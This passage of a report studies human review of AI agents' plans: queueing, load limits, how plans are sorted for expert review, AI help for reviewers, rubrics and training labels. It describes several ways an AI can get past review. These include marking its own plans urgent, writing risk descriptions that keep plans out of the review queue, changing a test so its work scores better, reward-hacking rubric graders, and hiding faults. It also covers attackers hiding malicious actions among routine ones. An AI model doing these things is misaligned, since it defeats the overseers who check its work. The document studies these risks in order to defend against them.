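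The people who set rules blocked a smaller share of the unrequested actions than either of the other groups, and 20 percentage points less than those who judged every action. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting up the rules. In 114 of 140 cases they had chosen "ask", which only postponed the decision. In this group, 148 unrequested actions went ahead, 133 of them because the person approved them when asked. Perhaps they assumed their rules had already dealt with anything dangerous.

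Engineers who know their network might write more decisive rules than members of the public would. The rules will save time only if the engineers answer yes or no in advance, so "ask" should be the exception. The company shouldn't create standing approvals just because its engineers have always approved a certain kind of plan. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than from growing trust.

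### Notice periods and load limits

The water company could require the AI to submit its plan a minimum time before the decision for foreseeable work, such as replacing a pump. This is easy to do, because the AI needs only minutes to write a plan. The extra notice also makes reviewers much easier to find, as the earlier calculations of availability showed.

The longer plans queue for review, the more notice the company needs. In the queueing example, getting 95% of plans a verdict in time takes about six duty hours of notice if every plan gets a one-hour review. It takes 18 duty hours with 1.5-hour reviews and 54, or almost seven working days, with 1.8-hour reviews. A plan made that far ahead may no longer suit the conditions, so the company should check it again before the crews begin.

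Notice periods need an exemption for emergencies, and people should decide when it applies. An AI that could label its own plans urgent could avoid the notice period for any of them.

A *load limit* slows the agents down when reviewers have too much to do. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and level of risk. If the load exceeds it, the organisation must slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. They suggest watching for warning signs, including how long requests have been waiting, how long reviewers spend on each one and how many planted errors they catch.

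Suppose the company's expert spends 1.5 hours on each plan, and the AI may not submit another while she has three in hand. In the queueing example, this limit cuts the mean wait from 4.5 hours to 1.2 but turns away about 15% of plans. If the AI submits those plans later, they still wait, but outside the expert's queue. A load limit therefore helps most when it makes the AI drop or combine plans that the company didn't really need. It also helps if the AI uses the delay to write its plan from newer data.

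Load limits can apply to the service itself. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo hadn't been able to help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. Waymo eventually paused service in the area and directed its cars to pull over and park. An organisation that sets such a limit beforehand doesn't have to debate it while the queue is growing.

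### How many plans to send to the expert

Sending fewer plans to an expert lets her review each one more thoroughly. In the queueing example, if she spends 1.8 hours on every plan, 81% of plans wait more than two hours. If the company sends her only 40% of the plans, 1.8-hour reviews keep her busy 36% of the time, and 18% of the plans she receives wait more than two hours. That is the same share as when she spends one hour on every plan.

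Verdicts still take longer because each review takes longer. About half of the plans the expert receives get a verdict within two hours, compared with 63% when she spends an hour on every plan. But the 60% of plans that aren't sent to her don't wait at all.

Whether this catches more faults depends on how well the company sorts the plans. If it chooses no better than chance, her miss rate is 9.1% for the plans she sees, but 30% of the others go ahead with a serious fault. The overall miss rate is then 22%, compared with 14% for one-hour reviews of every plan. To do better than 14%, the company has to send her at least 76% of the faulty plans.

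| Share of faulty plans that the sorting sends to the expert | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|
| 40% (chance) | 22% |
| 76% | 14% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 100% | 9% |

Sorting plans by potential harm may be worthwhile even if it can't predict which ones are faulty. Suppose the company sends her the 40% of plans that could do the most damage, and these are no more likely than the others to have a fault. For every 100 plans of both kinds, undetected faults fall from 5.7 to 3.7 among the dangerous plans but rise from 8.5 to 18 among the rest. This reduces total harm if a fault in a dangerous plan does at least five times as much harm as one in a less dangerous plan. Potential harm is probably also easier to estimate at a glance than the chance of a hidden fault.

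In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) argues that sending too many cases to a person can make a system less safe. Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, choosing mostly hard cases, and judged 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or a ban. Simple rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the others went ahead automatically.

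The simulated reviewer catches every danger until it has done a set number of reviews. After that, each review lowers its chance of catching a danger by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. Turan varied the threshold to find out how many actions the system should escalate.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all go to the reviewer |
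|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, safety was highest when the system escalated only some actions, because reviewing harmless actions used up attention that the reviewer needed for dangerous ones. An attacker could exploit this by hiding a malicious action among routine ones. When the system escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 routine actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. When it escalated only 26%, the attack didn't succeed until there were about 100 routine actions.

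Turan says the peak follows from the assumed fatigue and isn't a finding about real people. The modeled reviewer never takes a break, and nobody has fitted the curve to human reviewers. Turan alone also decided which labels counted as correct. When Turan had three AI personas label the actions in place of human reviewers, the personas agreed only moderately with one another, and their majority matched Turan's labels 74% of the time.

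The peak also depends on risk scores that sort plans better than chance. In Turan's model, even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of the dangers. If the scores were random, each extra review would still catch something on average, so sending every plan to the reviewer would be safest.

Some evidence comes from outside the simulation. Jarmak cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues in which sending selected cases to people improved detection of an AI's hidden misbehaviour by about 15% compared with blanket oversight, at the same false-alarm rate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, users had turned off approval prompts, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds in a session. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often too many prompts lead to harm.

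A specialist who reviews four plans a day is unlikely to tire in the same way as someone who approves a hundred commands. But her hours are limited, so the company still has a good reason not to send her harmless plans.

### Who does the sorting?

The easiest way to sort plans is to have the AI system describe the risks of its own plan, but then whether an expert reviews the plan depends on the same judgment the expert is supposed to check. If the AI doesn't know that a valve supplies a dialysis clinic, it will leave the clinic out of both the plan and the description. The plan will then look low-risk because of an omission that an expert should catch. An AI system whose training rewards finishing quickly might also learn to write descriptions that keep its plans out of the review queue.

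A second AI model may not solve this if it reads only the description. Yan tested a model that sorted software tools by what they could do, based on their names, descriptions and input formats. On 100 deliberately difficult tools that it hadn't seen, the model agreed with people about a tool's main action 90% of the time and about the full set of actions 69% of the time. The people had also judged the tools by their descriptions, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show what the tools really did. Yan didn't test descriptions written to mislead.

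The second model may also have the same blind spots as the first. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives no credit to checks by a model that shares its origins with the one that wrote the plan, however many there are. The second model's authority to sort plans should depend on tests of whether it misses the same faults as the first.

Sorting plans is safer when it relies on facts that ordinary software can read from them. Besanson's purchasing rule depends only on which tool the agent wants to use and the amount of money, so a reassuring description makes no difference. The water company could look up each valve on its own map and count the homes and clinics downstream. The software would also need to count related plans together, because two €30,000 orders would each fall below a €50,000 limit. A plan the software can't classify should go to a person.

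Rules like these won't catch every danger, so an expert should also check some of the plans that the sorting let through. In the queueing example, 60 of every 100 plans skip the expert. If she reviews three of those, chosen at random, that adds 5.4 hours to the 72 she spends on the other 40. After 1,000 plans, she has checked 30 that would otherwise have skipped review. If the sorting is no better than chance, she should have found about six with a serious fault. If it sends her 90% of the faulty plans, she should have found about one.

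## Getting more from each hour of expert time

Even if the water company sorts its plans well, its engineer still has to spend time on the ones that reach her. AI can help her review them, and software can apply judgements she wrote down when she had more time. The company can also use her past verdicts to train the AI system to write better plans. This training won't help with a plan due at eleven, but it may mean she has fewer faults to find next year.

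### AI help during a review

AI help can make a reviewer more accurate, or just more likely to agree with the AI. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a 2025 Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, tested this by asking online raters whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the fact-checker's confidence.

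The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of the human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, with people judging only 15% of the sentences.

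The researchers then tried nine kinds of help, each with different raters. Only one kind made raters significantly more accurate on the 280 low-confidence sentences. It gave them search results and quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters with this help were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the verdict was wrong, raters with this help did no worse than those without (64.0% against 61.5%).

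Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, at up to 86%, but significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also led to over-reliance. Raters may over-rely on a reasoned verdict because it spares them from working out what follows from the evidence, as they must with a quotation. Showing two AI arguments for opposite verdicts neither helped nor harmed, and raters may have ignored them.

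In a larger round, raters with quotations raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. But as the pool of raters gained practice, their unassisted accuracy on all sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then, quotations no longer helped, and the AI's full output, with verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate. A specialist has far more practice than these raters, which is another reason for her to record her own judgement before she sees the AI's.

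Jain also led a follow-up on tasks closer to plan review, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions, some of them about whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Some raters saw the AI's three best answers in random order, each with a short reason. For others, the AI split the task into parts, suggested answers to the parts it was confident about and left the rest blank. The table compares majority votes of three raters with and without this help.

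| Help | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three suggested answers | Up 7.3 points | Down from 36.7% to 20.6% | Down from 62.5% to 61.7% |
| Task split into parts | Up 11.5 points | Down from 36.2% to 21.8% | Up from 62.5% to 64.5% |

Overall accuracy is misleading here because a company that already has the AI's verdict needs a reviewer for the cases where the AI is wrong. In those cases, raters with help gave about two fifths fewer correct answers. Unassisted raters misjudged unsafe detailed plans about 10% of the time. This rose to 19% with three suggested answers and 15% with the task split into parts. Accuracy on safe plans went up, so the help seems to have made raters more willing to approve plans.

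If these effects stayed the same size, three suggested answers would raise overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 69% of the time. With a better AI, this kind of help could therefore look successful even though reviewers would catch a smaller share of the AI's remaining mistakes.

Splitting the task was meant to direct raters to the parts where the AI was unsure. But on questions about different cultures, for example, the AI had already filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly looked over its answers. The raters weren't specialists. The researchers also didn't assign them to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of the results.

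The follow-up also casts doubt on using the AI's confidence to decide when to rely on people. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and raters. Even with the best rule for each combination, choosing between the human and AI answers was on average 0.3 points less accurate than always using whichever source was better overall. DeepMind's fact-checker had well-calibrated confidence scores, but a company can't assume its own planning system does.

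### Summaries and critiques

A summary saves reading time, but an AI's summary of its own plan will probably leave out whatever the plan left out. The summary is more useful if it lists the choices the AI made without being told to and links each to its source. For the water plan, one entry might read "relies on valve 14 closing fully", with a link to that valve's last inspection, which the engineer could check in a minute.

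Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a tool of this kind for software projects. Ordinary software first groups the evidence by what the agent did. An AI monitor then compares the grouped evidence with the user's requirements and reports decisions the user should check. In one of their examples, an agent changes a test to accept answers with a similar meaning instead of exact matches, which changes what the final score means. With eight AI models as monitors, the tool usually helped them find such decisions and the evidence for them. The researchers didn't measure whether it makes human reviewers faster or more accurate.

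A critique lists possible faults. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 study of CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for bugs in code. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Critiques can also use up a short review. If an AI lists ten possible faults and the engineer needs five minutes to check each, she will spend 50 minutes on them, and many may be minor, as they were in the research agents' reviews. She would do better to ask only for the three most harmful faults, with the evidence for each.

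### Splitting a plan among specialists

The water company could give the hydraulic part of a plan to an engineer and the health part to a microbiologist. The verdict would come sooner, but this wouldn't save expert time. Suppose one person who knew both fields would need 120 minutes, including ten to learn the goal and the constraints. Two specialists working at once would each need those ten minutes plus 55 for their own half, so the verdict would come after 65 minutes but the review would take 130 minutes of expert time. The company would also have to find both people, which in the earlier example it could do only 24% of the time at short notice.

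Splitting can also hide faults that involve both parts. The microbiologist might approve a dose of chlorine because she assumes the water will take an hour to reach the first homes, while the engineer approves a route that gets it there in 20 minutes. To catch such faults, each specialist should write down what she needs from the other part, such as "at least an hour in the pipes", and one person should compare the lists before the crews start.

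For some problems, no specialist can say what the right answer is, but each can say what it isn't. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness has nothing to do with the heart without knowing what it is. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use such judgements to estimate how often an AI system is right on multiple-choice questions. For each question, they pick one option at random and ask a specialist in that field whether it is correct. On the questions where the specialist rules the option out, the AI's accuracy is:

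accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

*K* is the number of options, and *q* is how often the AI avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. With four options and a *q* of 90%, the AI's accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. The correction is necessary because an AI that picks a wrong answer will often avoid the ruled-out option by luck. Each of these judgements carries less information than a full answer, so at 70% accuracy the company would need almost four times as many of them for an equally precise estimate.

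This method measures how reliable an AI system is over many questions, so reviewers can't use it to approve a particular plan. A specialist who can judge only one part of the water plan can still reject the whole plan if that part is dangerous.

### Rubrics that software applies

A *rubric* is a written list of what a good plan must contain or avoid. If an expert writes one in advance, an AI grader can check each plan against it in moments, and the expert's work doesn't grow with the number of plans.

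In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to teach a model to write research plans. Other AI models read published papers and extracted from each a research goal and ten requirements that a good plan for it should meet. The model then practised writing plans, and a copy of the model from before this training graded them. A requirement counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws.

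To find out whether the plans had really improved, the researchers recruited 25 machine-learning experts. For each of 100 research goals, three experts compared a plan from the trained model with one from the original, with 45 minutes for each comparison. That adds up to 225 hours of expert time, so the researchers ran the study only once, at the end.

The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and scored it 7.9 out of 10 on average, against 7.3 for the original model's plan. They thought it met the requirements better in 77% of comparisons and was sounder in 73%, but they found it clearer in only 44% and more feasible in only 36%. Training had made the plans more thorough but also more complicated, which is a drawback if a crew has to carry one out quickly. The experts also considered 84% of the rubric requirements necessary for a good plan.

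An AI grader can apply a rubric reliably and still be a poor judge of which plan is better. When three leading AI models voted on the same comparisons, their agreement with the experts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the experts don't seem to have agreed much with each other either. All three experts preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original's for two. If each had independently chosen the trained model's plan with a probability of 70%, we would expect all three to prefer the trained model's plan for about 34 goals and the original's for about three.

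Graders agree much more on narrow questions than on overall judgements. *Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) grades research plans with yes/no questions, such as whether a plan defines a measure of success. Two people who graded 30 plans gave the same answer to 88.4% of the questions, with a kappa of 0.768. That kappa isn't directly comparable with the 0.297 agreement between people and AI about which of two plans is better, but the gap suggests that an organisation should ask an AI grader specific questions and leave the overall judgement to an expert.

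All the AI graders in the Idea2Plan study were lenient. When GPT-5, the most accurate, marked a requirement as met, people disagreed about 8% of the time, compared with 26% for the cheaper GPT-5-mini. If GPT-5 marked ten requirements as met and its errors were independent, the chance that at least one was not met would be 57%. The engineer should therefore check the most important items herself, even if the software has passed them.

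### What a rubric misses

A rubric covers only the faults its author thought of, so it is weakest on new kinds of plan. Suppose a water company's engineers wrote a rubric after years of dealing with burst mains, and the AI now proposes reversing the flow through an old pipe. This could stir up decades of sediment and turn the water brown. If the engineers hadn't thought of that, the plan could pass every item. A good plan might also fail because it leaves out a step that the new approach makes unnecessary.

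The software could list the steps that no rubric item covers, and the engineer could start with those. An AI might miss some, but even a rough list would point her to the parts of the plan that nobody had considered in advance.

A model trained against a rubric may also learn to satisfy the rubric's wording without meeting its purpose. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, using one of two AI graders to score the answers. Three stronger AI models then checked the grades. The weaker grader's scores kept rising during training, but the stronger models' scores soon levelled off. By the end, the three stronger models unanimously rejected 65% of the requirements that the weaker grader newly credited as met in medicine, and 75% in science.

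The graders' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size, which are easy to imagine in a water plan:

- The plan meets half of a requirement. The rubric asks for tankers at the hospital and a warning to dialysis patients, and the plan includes only the tankers.
- The grader reads in something that the plan never says. The plan mentions "vulnerable customers", and the grader assumes that it will warn dialysis patients.
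- The plan is on the right topic but doesn't do what the rubric asks. It discusses pressure at the hospital without keeping it above the required level.

A stronger grader helped a great deal, but the panel still rejected 15% to 28% of newly credited requirements. Even with this grader, the rubric missed some faults. AI judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the rubric rewarded including things, so a model could gain points by adding claims, some of them wrong.

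Similarly, Goel and colleagues found that after about 120 training steps, their model's scores from its own grader kept rising, but scores from a stronger grader no longer rose with them. Later plans had more superfluous detail, so the researchers used the model from step 100.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some of the rubric's requirements at each training step, so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training begins. Neither method can add a requirement covering a danger that nobody has thought of.

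The water company could have this problem even without training anything. Suppose the grader wrongly passes 10% of faulty plans, and the AI may resubmit a plan until it passes. If every attempt is faulty and the grader's errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that a faulty plan will pass within five attempts. The company should limit the number of attempts and show the engineer the rejected versions.

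### Cheap labels or expert ones

In training, a *label* is a judgement that a model learns from, such as "this plan is safe". An organisation can buy many cheap labels or a few good ones, and *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* called in 2024 for research on this choice. Later that year, Mallen and Belrose tested the trade-off in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, using simple questions with known answers. They assumed that a correct label cost $1 and a label from a small, error-prone AI model cost 10 cents.

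Buying only cheap labels worked best with a budget of $64 or less, because 64 correct labels were too few to train the model. With $1,024 or more, buying only correct labels worked best. For budgets in between, the best choice was a mixture, with the model learning from the cheap labels first and then the correct ones. With $257, for example, the best mixture was roughly 1,200 cheap labels and 135 correct ones, and the trained model was right 77% of the time.

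The models are now old, but the trade-off remains. Larger models seemed to need fewer labels, so a small number of expert labels becomes more attractive as AI improves. The budgets don't apply to expert review, where one label may cost hundreds of dollars.

A rushed expert's labels may also be worse than their price suggests. A six-minute verdict costs a tenth as much as an hour-long one, the same ratio as in the experiment. But on the invented curve for missed faults, a six-minute review would catch only about 8% of faulty plans. The expert would label the other 92% "sound", which would teach the model that those plans' faults are acceptable, and adding more labels of the same kind wouldn't correct this.

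Experts can also make each judgement more useful by explaining it. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this on tasks that are hard to verify, including planning the first experiment for an AI alignment project. The model trains with an AI grader until its plans stop improving by the expert's standards. The expert then writes detailed comments on some of the newest plans, the grader learns from the comments, and training continues.

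For experiment plans, this matched the results of training directly on the expert's scores while using a tenth as many expert judgements. Turning the expert's comments into a rubric for the cheap grader worked less well. It achieved only about 35% of the possible improvement, no more than with the grader's original instructions. This suggests that much of what an expert knows about a good plan doesn't fit into a rubric.

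The "expert" in these experiments was a stronger AI model, so the results don't show how well the method works with human experts. The method would still need a lot of expert time. Direct training took up to about 100,000 judgements, and even a tenth of that, at half an hour each, would take 5,000 hours, or almost three years of one specialist's work. Experts would also have to give feedback during training.

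### What helps with a plan due in two hours

A list of the AI's decisions, with evidence, can help the engineer with the plan in front of her. Splitting the plan also helps if a second specialist is free. A rubric helps only if somebody wrote and tested it before the emergency. If that work takes an engineer 16 hours and the rubric saves 15 minutes per review, the company recovers the time after 64 plans, which is more than a year at one urgent plan a week. A rubric for routine plans would recover the time sooner, and the hours it saved could go to urgent plans.

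Labels don't help with today's plan, but training the AI on them can make later reviews more effective. If training reduced the share of faulty plans in the invented case from 30% to 20%, the miss rate after an hour's review would fall from 14.2% to 10.5%, which is about what an hour and a half achieves now. This assumes that training removes only faults she can find. If training instead taught the AI to hide its faults better, her reviews would have to get longer.
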